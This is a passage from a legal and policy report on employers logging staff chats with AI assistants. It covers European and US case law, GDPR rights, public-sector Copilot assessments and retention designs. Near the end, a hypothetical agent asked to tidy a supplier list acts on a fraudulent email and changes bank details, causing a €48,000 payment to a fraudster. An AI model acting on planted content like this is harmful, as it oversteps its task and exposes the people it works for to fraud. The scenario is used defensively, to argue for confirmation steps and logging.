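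Caird complained only of unfair dismissal, so the tribunal did not rule on whether BT was entitled to search three months of messages. Workers in other British cases have objected to the search itself. In the Employment Tribunal's *Ms K L Coleman v Thermoelectric Conversion Systems Ltd* (2026), a finance administrator resigned after managers read long private WhatsApp conversations on a work computer and used them in disciplinary proceedings. The employer had also prevented a union companion from taking a proper part in the hearing. The tribunal treated the resignation as an unfair dismissal, and HR Grapevine's *Employee unfairly dismissed after boss read WhatsApp messages about 'steamy' audiobook* (2026) puts the award at around £8,000.

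In *J Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled for the employer. The regulator had searched the work computer of an employee it suspected of sending a colleague an anonymous email. The search did not make the dismissal unfair, because the regulator did not rely on what it found. A firm that reads more than it should can therefore still dismiss fairly on other evidence, although the worker may have a separate claim under data protection law.

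### French limits on reusing logs

In France, the Court of Cassation, the highest court for employment disputes, ruled on April 9, 2025 (no. 23-13.159) that an employer had used its log files unlawfully. The employer had accused a worker of deleting company files and sending others to a private address. It had used the logs to identify the worker by IP address, the number that identifies a computer on a network. The court held that the IP address was personal data. The use was unlawful because the employer had collected the logs for another purpose and used them to check on one worker without that worker's consent.

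The French Court of Cassation decided in December 2023 that judges may admit unlawful evidence if the employer cannot prove its case without it and the intrusion is proportionate. If the sales manager worked in Paris and mail server records showed that the client list had been sent outside the firm, the firm would struggle to argue that it also needed the chat log.

French law also limits what an employer may punish someone for. In September 2024, the same court declared a dismissal void because the employer had based it on private messages, even though the employee had sent them from a work mailbox. A worker who insulted a manager in a prompt could argue that the prompt was at least as private, since no colleague received it. No French ruling appears to have settled this question for AI assistants.

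### When German courts admit unlawful evidence

German courts are more willing to admit a log, particularly if the worker knew about it and the misconduct was deliberate. In case 2 AZR 296/22, which the Federal Labour Court decided on June 29, 2023, a foundry accused a worker of entering the site, leaving before the shift began and still collecting pay for it. The foundry relied on recordings from a visible camera at the gate. It had promised on a sign there to keep recordings for only 96 hours, but it viewed them much later.

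The court held that the recordings could be used as evidence even if the foundry had broken data protection law. A worker who deliberately cheats an employer in front of a known camera usually cannot rely on privacy to keep the footage out of court. The court would exclude evidence only if using it would violate the worker's constitutional rights, for example because the monitoring was especially intrusive.

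The same judgment is the reason why the evidence clause in the Bochum model agreement would not bind a judge.

A chat log may be closer to a keylogger, which records everything a person types, than to a camera at a gate. In case 2 AZR 681/16 (2017), an employer installed a keylogger on a web developer's computer and found that the developer had been working on a private game. The employer had announced that it would record internet traffic and the use of its systems, but the Federal Labour Court excluded the evidence because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it started recording, and the dismissal failed.

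If the Munich office had recorded every prompt just in case, a worker would probably cite the keylogger ruling. The firm would reply that its works council had agreed to the log, its notice had described it, and software had checked prompts for one specific danger. This argument would probably succeed for the client list but fail for a prompt showing that someone had spent an hour planning a holiday.

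Metadata can be misleading as well as unlawful to use. On July 7, 2026, a court in The Hague set aside a dismissal that an employer had based on a secret analysis of login times, according to Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal*. The employer lacked an adequate legal ground under the GDPR and could have used a less intrusive method. The court added that being off the company network does not prove that someone did no work. By the same reasoning, a day without prompts to an AI assistant does not prove it either.

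### Chats in American lawsuits

In a US federal civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. It covers anything relevant to a claim or defence that is proportionate to the case and not privileged. The firm has to hand over any such documents it controls, including chats stored on Microsoft's servers.

Discovery can help workers as much as employers. Suppose a New York worker sues for pregnancy discrimination, and a manager had asked the assistant to "make this rejection sound less about maternity leave". The worker's lawyer could demand the chat, which might be the best evidence in the case. The firm could not refuse merely because the manager considered it a private draft.

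Two kinds of protection can keep a document out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communication with a lawyer for legal advice. Work product protection covers material that a party or its representative prepares because of litigation. In February 2026, two federal judges disagreed on whether material prepared with a consumer AI tool was protected.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal defendant who already had lawyers used Claude to prepare material for the defence. The judge in New York refused attorney-client privilege because Claude is not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy ruled out a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The judge also refused work product protection because the lawyers had not asked for the material.

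In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a worker suing for employment discrimination without a lawyer had used a consumer AI tool to prepare the case. The company demanded the material, but a judge in Michigan denied the request, calling AI systems "tools, not persons".

The cases differ partly because Warner had no lawyer. People who represent themselves do the preparation a lawyer would otherwise do, and the federal civil rule expressly covers documents that a party prepares. Attorney-client privilege is also easier to lose. Telling almost any outsider can end it, while work product protection normally survives unless the document reaches the opponent or is likely to. The Michigan judge found that typing into an AI tool neither gave the material to the opponent nor made that likely. Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges do not have to follow them.

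Neither case involved an employer's own assistant, which would be much riskier for a worker to use. If the New York worker uses the firm's Copilot to prepare a claim against the firm, the firm already has a copy of the chat, so even the reasoning in *Warner* would offer little help. American courts have faced a similar problem when workers emailed their own lawyers from company accounts. Since *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005), many of them have asked whether the company banned personal use, whether it monitored the account, whether others had a right to read it, and whether the worker knew. The firm's clear notice that it records chats would count against the worker on most of these points.

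The employer's own chats may have better protection. A business contract that restricts what the vendor can do with prompts supports a claim of confidentiality against outsiders. In the British case *Munir*, an immigration tribunal remarked that putting client letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, and named Copilot as a tool without that risk. English courts have not ruled directly on AI and privilege. Clifford Chance expects that a personnel officer's request to a company assistant for legal advice will usually not be privileged, because the assistant is not a lawyer. An officer who wants advice about a dismissal is therefore safer asking the firm's solicitor. A draft email asking the solicitor for that advice might be privileged.

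### A worker's right to a copy

European workers can get their chats without suing. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, normally free and within a month. The employer can take two more months if the request is complex. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data because they reflect the candidate's knowledge and thinking. Prompts typed under a worker's account should qualify for the same reason.

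The worker can openly ask for a copy of the log to prepare a claim. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court held that a patient could get a free copy of medical records to prepare a claim against a dentist. The worker's copy must also be complete enough to make sense. Caird's case shows why, since an earlier message changed the meaning of the one BT objected to.

The right covers data about the worker in other people's chats, which may be more useful than the worker's own chats. If a manager asks the assistant to write "an improvement plan that Anna can't pass", the prompt is Anna's personal data. HCR Law's *Legal professional privilege, generative AI and the workplace* and Clifford Chance both report that British employers already receive requests for AI prompts.

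A worker can also ask who has read their chat log. In the *Pankki S* case (2023), a Finnish bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had viewed his customer data. The EU Court held that he could find out when and why they had done so. He could get their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the colleagues' rights also had to be taken into account. The sales manager could use the same right to find out whether anyone had opened the chat before the compliance officer approved access.

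Other people's rights limit what the employer hands over. If a prompt contains a colleague's diagnosis or a customer's address, the employer should black that out and release the rest. Clifford Chance describes a December 2025 case in which France's highest administrative court took this approach. Three employees involved in a harassment investigation had asked for their data, and the employer called the requests excessive. The court disagreed, but let the employer remove information whose release would harm others. Employers can usually also withhold their lawyers' advice, and in Britain they only have to make a reasonable and proportionate search.

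The invented firm's search would be short. A worker who sends 20 prompts a day has 60 in a three-day log, compared with 5,000 in a year's archive. But a short retention period can also hurt the worker, because a helpful chat may be deleted before they request it. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a worker who needs data for a legal claim can require the employer to keep it even though the employer no longer needs it. The worker has to ask before the software deletes it. In Britain, deleting data to avoid such a request is a crime, as it is for public records.

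New York workers have no general right of this kind and usually have to wait for discovery.

### What unlawful logging can cost

An employer that logs or reads chats unlawfully may face several consequences, and only some of them help the worker.

| Consequence | Where it matters most | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine from a regulator | EU and UK | The state gets the money |
| Damages for the privacy breach | EU, UK and California | European awards are often small |
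| Compensation for dismissal | UK, France and the Netherlands | It depends on the dismissal, and a worker who kept the job gets nothing |
| Return to the job | Germany, and some cases in Italy, France and the US | Many workers settle for money instead |
| Excluded evidence | Italy, and sometimes Germany and France | The employer may have other proof |

Fines can be by far the largest sum an employer has to pay. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million. Managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on workers' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used the notes in employment decisions. Up to 50 managers could read some of them. A chat archive could contain the same kind of information without anyone taking notes.

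Damages for an individual are harder to get. The German worker whose employer sent too much data to its parent company won €200. In February 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court gave nothing to a former worker whose employer had answered an access request late, although a lower court had awarded €10,000. California's wiretap law is a much greater threat to an employer because it sets a fixed minimum award per violation.

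For someone who has lost a job, the dismissal claim usually matters more. A German worker who wins normally remains employed in law, though many use this to negotiate a severance payment. In the US, the NLRB can order an employer to take back a worker it dismissed for union activity and to pay the wages the worker lost. British tribunals rarely order reinstatement, but the UK is due to abolish the cap on unfair dismissal awards, now £123,543, on January 1, 2027. From the same date, workers are due to gain protection from unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years.

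Suppose the firm had never told anyone about its log and dismissed the sales manager over the prompt alone. In Milan, it probably could not use the chat, because it had not told workers about its checks. In Munich, the secrecy would make the case similar to the keylogger ruling. A London tribunal would probably read the chat but ask whether the firm had investigated fairly. In New York, employers can dismiss most workers without a good reason, so the manager would probably stay dismissed. The firm would risk a $500 penalty for the missing notice and possibly a wiretap claim.

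## A design for one firm in four jurisdictions

Some of the rules the invented firm has collected conflict when a single system has to follow all of them. Several public bodies have built such systems and published the paperwork, which private companies rarely do. The firm can compare its plan with these documents and avoid the mistakes they contain.

### What public bodies have published

The European Labour Authority, the EU agency that deals with work across borders, gives its staff Copilot to draft, summarise and analyse documents. *Microsoft365 Copilot at ELA*, the agency's 2024 record, states that it also processes their prompts and the answers "for monitoring purposes", to comply with the language models' terms of use. But a later page states that Copilot saves no chats and offers organisations no auditing.

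The second description mentions closing the browser and seeing advertisements, so the agency seems to have copied it from a different product, a web version of Copilot. The record gives storage periods for account data and for content after the subscription ends, but not for chats during the subscription. It also states that no data leave the European Economic Area, but gives a legal basis for sending data outside it. No newer record appears to have replaced this one. A worker who trusted this record could easily believe that nobody at the agency can read an old chat.

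Two other EU bodies, the food safety agency and the Economic and Social Committee, cite their public tasks as the legal ground for using Copilot (EFSA, 2026; EESC, 2026). The invented firm can copy such bodies' settings but needs a different legal ground.

The Dutch assessments went deeper because the assessors tested the product. In December 2024, the government's negotiating team for large software suppliers concluded that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully (SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025)). A parallel assessment for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, found four high risks. By September 2025, two of these had fallen to medium, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). These two were that Copilot makes up or omits facts about people and that Microsoft keeps pseudonymised usage metadata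 for 18 months.

PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* reports that the testers recorded 208 types of telemetry event, which are messages the software sends to Microsoft about how it is used. A customer can shorten the 18 months only by deleting the worker's account or leaving Microsoft 365. SURF stopped advising against Copilot, but told institutions to weigh each use and to block web searches through Bing.

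*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) reports that a reassessment in May 2026 left the advice and both medium risks in place. Kimmijser, who works for Microsoft, stresses that the data kept for 18 months contain no customer content. Even so, the invented firm could delete its own metadata after 90 days while Microsoft keeps separate data for another 15 months. The firm's notice should mention this.

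Microsoft has also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, which should stop Copilot from evaluating employees based on workplace messages, but it does not prevent a manager from exporting the chats and using another program to evaluate the employees.

### The Norwegian trial and two stricter schedules

Norway's data protection authority and NTNU, a university with 9,000 staff, examined Copilot together. Their final report, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), concludes that the chat log probably falls under Norway's ban on monitoring how workers use electronic equipment. The employer's intention doesn't matter, because the log shows much of the working day and the employer can search it. The ban would not apply if the worker alone could open the log.

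The authority thought NTNU might still be allowed to keep the log to find and fix faults in the service, under the exception for running a network. NTNU could not tell whether a worker who deleted a chat also deleted the copy that administrators could search. It decided against giving Copilot to everyone and started with selected roles.

The university now offers its staff the simpler Copilot Chat. Its rules on log access, set out in NTNU's *Copilot*, are more specific than most. Only operations and security staff in the IT department can open the logs. They must first activate their access in three steps, and the system permanently records each access. They may open the logs to handle security incidents, faults that users report, legal duties and users' requests for their own data. NTNU does not use the logs to check on people or investigate cheating, and it tells users before or after any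 access.

The storage rules are weaker. A chat disappears from the mailbox 30 days after the user deletes it, but can stay in backups for another six months. If the user never deletes it, the rules for email apply, and the page doesn't give a number of days. The page also says that Copilot deletes uploaded files after the session, but that a copy stays in the user's OneDrive.

The UK's data protection regulator planned a shorter retention period when it tested Copilot on about 30 of its own staff. *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (Yacomine, 2024), an early draft, sets retention at 7 days for prompts, 90 days for audit data and 30 days for usage reports. Administrators could search prompts after a data breach or for an investigation. The draft lists internal specialists to consult, but not the staff whose prompts the regulator would keep.

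Denmark's government has gone furthest in requiring tests. Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is a model assessment for public authorities, written with an IT agency that serves about 42,000 users. Each authority must set its own deletion periods, enforce them by technical means, and test regularly that deletion works. It must also tell staff beforehand that it logs their use. The assessment rates the remaining risk as low to medium.

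Danish authorities will also generally have to check samples of the audit log to catch staff who open files they do not need for their work. In Norway, the same checks could break the ban on monitoring. The hypothetical firm therefore cannot assume that a design approved in one GDPR country will be allowed in another.

### Settings for the four offices

The hypothetical firm uses Copilot in all four offices. Its plan combines the retention schedule and staged review from earlier sections, and keeps records of agents' actions separate from the text of chats. The table marks each choice as required by law, prudent or uncertain.

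| Choice | Munich | Milan | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored | Every chat. **Uncertain:** a regulator might accept only the passwords found | **Prudent:** only the passwords found, until the unions agree to more | Every chat. **Uncertain**, as in Munich | Every chat. **Prudent** to store no more than the other offices |
| Days kept | Text 3, metadata 90. **Required:** no longer than the purpose needs. **Uncertain:** the exact numbers | Metadata 21 without an agreement, or text 3 and metadata 90 with one. **Uncertain:** the 21 days come from email | Text 3, metadata 90. **Required** and **uncertain**, as in Munich | Text 3, metadata 6 months. **Prudent.** **Required:** longer for lawsuits and some personnel records |
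| Who reads | Security analysts in Europe, without names at first. **Prudent**, and binding once in the works agreement | The same analysts. **Prudent**, and binding once in the union agreement | The same analysts. **Prudent** | New York analysts. **Prudent.** **Required:** no spying on union activity |
| Who must agree | **Required:** the works council or a conciliation committee | **Required** for most stored records: union representatives or the labour inspectorate. **Uncertain:** the password check alone | Nobody. **Prudent** to consult staff | Nobody, unless staff have a union. **Prudent:** each worker's signed consent |
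| Notice | **Required:** purpose, legal ground, recipients, storage periods and rights | **Required:** the same, plus how the firm carries out checks | **Required:** the same as Munich, plus a warning about interception to everyone who may use the system | **Required:** the state's short warning, posted and acknowledged. **Prudent:** the full notice |
| Use in discipline | **Prudent:** only for serious, deliberate misuse. **Uncertain:** whether a court would admit the chat | **Required:** proper notice and any necessary agreement first. **Prudent** limit as in Munich | **Required:** a fair investigation. **Prudent** limit as in Munich | **Required:** no punishment for protected activity. **Prudent** limit as in Munich |

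Microsoft's software deletes chats later than the three days in the table. One run of its clean-up job moves expired chats into a holding folder and the next run deletes them, according to Økonomistyrelsen. If the job ran once a week, a chat could remain for up to 17 days. The firm should measure the delay and change its notice to something like "three days, plus up to two weeks while the software finishes deleting".

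Three days is also shorter than any period in the published documents. That makes the plan easier to defend to a regulator, but the firm may have underestimated how often its security team will need older chats. A trial could show whether it has. If the team often needs chats that have already been deleted, the firm can ask the works council for seven days and cite those cases as evidence.

### One strict rule or four local ones

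No city is strictest on everything, so the firm has no single strictest law to apply everywhere. Milan has the shortest retention period for metadata, Munich gives workers' representatives the most power over whether logging starts, and New York's courts punish companies that delete evidence. If the firm applied Milan's 21-day limit everywhere, it would lose records that help its other offices trace slow attacks, and it would still need an exception for American lawsuits.

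Local settings take more time to maintain. Six choices in four cities make 24 settings, compared with six under a common rule. If a relevant update arrived every month and checking one setting took an hour, the firm would spend 288 hours a year on local settings and 72 on common ones. Updates arrive that often in practice, and some need more than an hour. In March 2026, NTNU restricted employees' use of Copilot to Teams because Microsoft was expanding the Outlook version and the university needed time to assess the change.

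Local settings also fail when people in different offices work together. If New York kept text for a year and Munich for three days, a Munich worker's questions to Copilot in a shared Teams meeting would remain in a New York colleague's mailbox for a year. The Munich works council could reasonably say the firm had broken its promise.

The fairest practical design is a common rule for the text of chats and local rules for the rest. Every office would delete text on the same schedule, hide names at first and ban productivity scores. Local law would determine approval, notice and how long the firm keeps metadata. New York workers would gain protection that state law does not give them. Milan would store less text until the firm reached an agreement there.

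Some managers in New York will object that a German works council is setting their rules. The objection is fair if the common rule stops them from doing something useful and lawful, such as keeping a broker's messages to clients. The separate archive in the retention schedule already covers those messages, so the firm can keep the three-day retention period for everyone else.

### When a New York analyst opens a Munich chat

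The firm might want its American analysts to cover the night in Munich, since 3 a.m. there is 9 p.m. in New York. An analyst in New York might then open a Munich worker's chat while the file stays in a German data centre.

Whether the New York office's remote viewing of the chat counts as a transfer under the GDPR depends on how the firm is organised. The EU's data protection authorities define a transfer as one organisation making data available to another outside the European Economic Area. If the New York office is a separate company, viewing the chat remotely is a transfer. If both offices belong to the same legal entity, it probably isn't, but the firm still has to protect the chat against risks such as a demand from an American court.

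A separate New York company needs a legal route for the transfer. It can join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a scheme under which American companies promise to follow European-style rules, and declare that its membership covers personnel data. Or the two companies can sign the European Commission's standard contract clauses and assess whether American law would undermine them. The firm would be wise to prepare both, because the EU Court of Justice struck down two predecessors of the framework, in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court rejected a challenge to the current one in September 2025, and the challenger, the French politician Philippe Latombe, appealed.

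Even with a valid route for the transfer, the access is lawful only if the firm has a reason for the New York analyst in particular to read the chat. The German worker won €200 because the employer had sent unnecessary data to its American parent's systems. The works agreement must also allow the access, and the notice must tell Munich staff that their data may go to the United States.

The firm can avoid most of this on the night shift. The software could send the analyst in New York an alert with a code for the account, the type of problem and a button to lock the account. The analyst could then stop an attack without seeing the worker's words, and a colleague in Europe would read the extract in the morning. The firm would still need the contract because the code is personal data, but a mistake would expose far less.

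A London analyst can cover for Munich without standard contract clauses, because the European Commission has recognised UK data protection law as adequate and renewed that decision in December 2025. The works agreement still has to permit the arrangement.

Data can also leave Europe without an analyst being involved. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature could throw your GDPR compliance into question* describes "flex routing", which sends some Copilot requests to data centres in the United States, Canada or Australia when European ones run short of capacity. Microsoft switched it on by default for customer accounts created after March 25, 2026. The requests are encrypted in transit, but the computers there must decrypt them to answer. The firm should switch flex routing off for its European offices before the first worker logs in, or describe it in the notice and the transfer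 assessment.

### A suspected leak

A client calls to say that a competitor has a copy of the client's draft contract. Teams in Munich and New York wrote it with Copilot a month ago, long enough ago that the chats are gone.

The metadata still show which accounts had the assistant open the file. Suppose there are 11. The security team compares those accounts with the firm's mail records and finds that one of them sent the contract to a private address. The compliance officer approves revealing only that account holder's name, and nobody has to read a chat.

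If the contract contains personal data, the GDPR also requires the firm to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The firm could miss this deadline if its compliance officer is away for three days, so the review procedure needs a deputy.

The design works less well if the contract came from Milan and the firm has no union agreement there. The metadata would have expired after 21 days, leaving the firm with only its mail and file records. This example is a much better argument to put to the Milan unions than a general appeal to security.

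### An agent that changes a bank account

A worker in New York asks an agent to tidy the supplier list. In a shared Milan folder, the agent finds an email that appears to be from a supplier, and it replaces the supplier's bank details with those in the email. The accounts department then pays €48,000 to a fraudster. The real supplier complains five weeks later.

The firm first suspends the agent's right to change records and calls the bank. The action record, which the firm keeps for six months, gives the time of the change and identifies the email. Investigators can open the email in the mailbox where it arrived, so the firm does not need to keep the agent's copy.

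The firm cannot find out what the worker asked for, because it kept instructions for longer only when an agent did something hard to undo, such as making a payment. Changing a bank account number did not count, because anyone can change it back in seconds. The firm should also keep instructions for longer when an agent changes where money or data will go later, and have the agent ask the worker to confirm the change.

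The event also involved a data transfer that nobody approved. The agent ran under a New York account and copied text from a Milan email into its transcript. If the New York office is a separate company, its software moved Italian personal data to the United States. The contract between the two companies should cover such transfers, but it would be safer to keep each office's agents out of the other offices' folders unless a project needs them there.

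### A New York court asks for Munich chats

A worker in New York sues for discrimination after losing a promotion. A director in Munich made the decision, and the worker's lawyer demands a year of the director's chats.

Most of the chats no longer exist, because the firm deleted them routinely before it could foresee the claim. The rest fall under a legal hold. If the director sends 20 prompts each working day and the case lasts 18 months, a hold on the whole account would collect about 7,500 prompts. A lawyer in Munich should instead review the chats every few days, before they expire, and keep those about the promotion.

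The court will then ask whether the New York company controls the remaining chats. Federal courts in New York often look at whether a company has the practical ability to obtain a document. If the New York company's analysts can search Munich mailboxes, the firm will struggle to deny control. Blocking that access helps, but it may not be enough if the company can get the files by asking Munich for them.

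German and American law may now conflict. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the firm needs an international agreement or another ground for transfer to send data abroad, even if a foreign court orders it to. Article 49 allows occasional transfers that are necessary for a legal claim. The EU's data protection authorities expect a company to consider first whether anonymous or pseudonymised data would be enough.

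American judges do not have to defer to these rules. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that litigants need not use the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for obtaining evidence abroad. Judges weigh factors such as how important and specific the request is, where the information came from, and whether the requesting party could get it another way. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a federal court in California ordered a company to produce the emails of an employee in Britain despite the GDPR.

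The firm's best course is to narrow the dispute before the judge has to choose. Its lawyers search the director's chats in Munich and remove material about unrelated people and subjects. They then offer the relevant chats under a court order that limits who may read them. If the judge will wait, the parties can use the Hague Convention, since Germany has accepted some requests for specific documents under it since 2022. The firm should tell the director what it is sending and why.

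The short retention period helps the firm more here than any of these arguments, but the outcome for the remaining chats is uncertain. Producing only a narrow set of them may satisfy the judge and still lead to a complaint to a German regulator, and an employer cannot get both the judge and the regulator to approve the production in advance.

### Checks an outsider could run

A works council, union or auditor can test much of this design without reading anybody else's chats.

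The most useful check is to compare the deletion schedule with an export. A volunteer in each city uses the assistant for two months. The firm then exports everything it holds under the volunteers' accounts, including the hidden mailbox folder, and sorts it by date. If the export contains a six-week-old prompt, the firm has to find the legal hold or faulty setting that explains it. In the three European cities, a worker can run a slower version of this check alone by asking for a copy of all their chats older than a month, and the firm should reply that it has none.

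An auditor can also list every account in New York that has permission to search a mailbox in Munich, Milan or London. The list should be empty under this design. If it isn't, the auditor can check the access log to see whether anyone has used the permission.

The paperwork needs testing too. The European Labour Authority's record would have failed a simple test in which someone deletes a chat and then asks an administrator to search for it. For the invented firm, the auditor should compare the notice with the live settings for flex routing, web search and memories, and check that the notice mentions the metadata that Microsoft keeps for 18 months.

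The auditor should ask for the administrators' record of settings changes to find out whether logging in Munich began before the works council signed. An export of the chats cannot show this, because the firm will have deleted the earliest ones on schedule.
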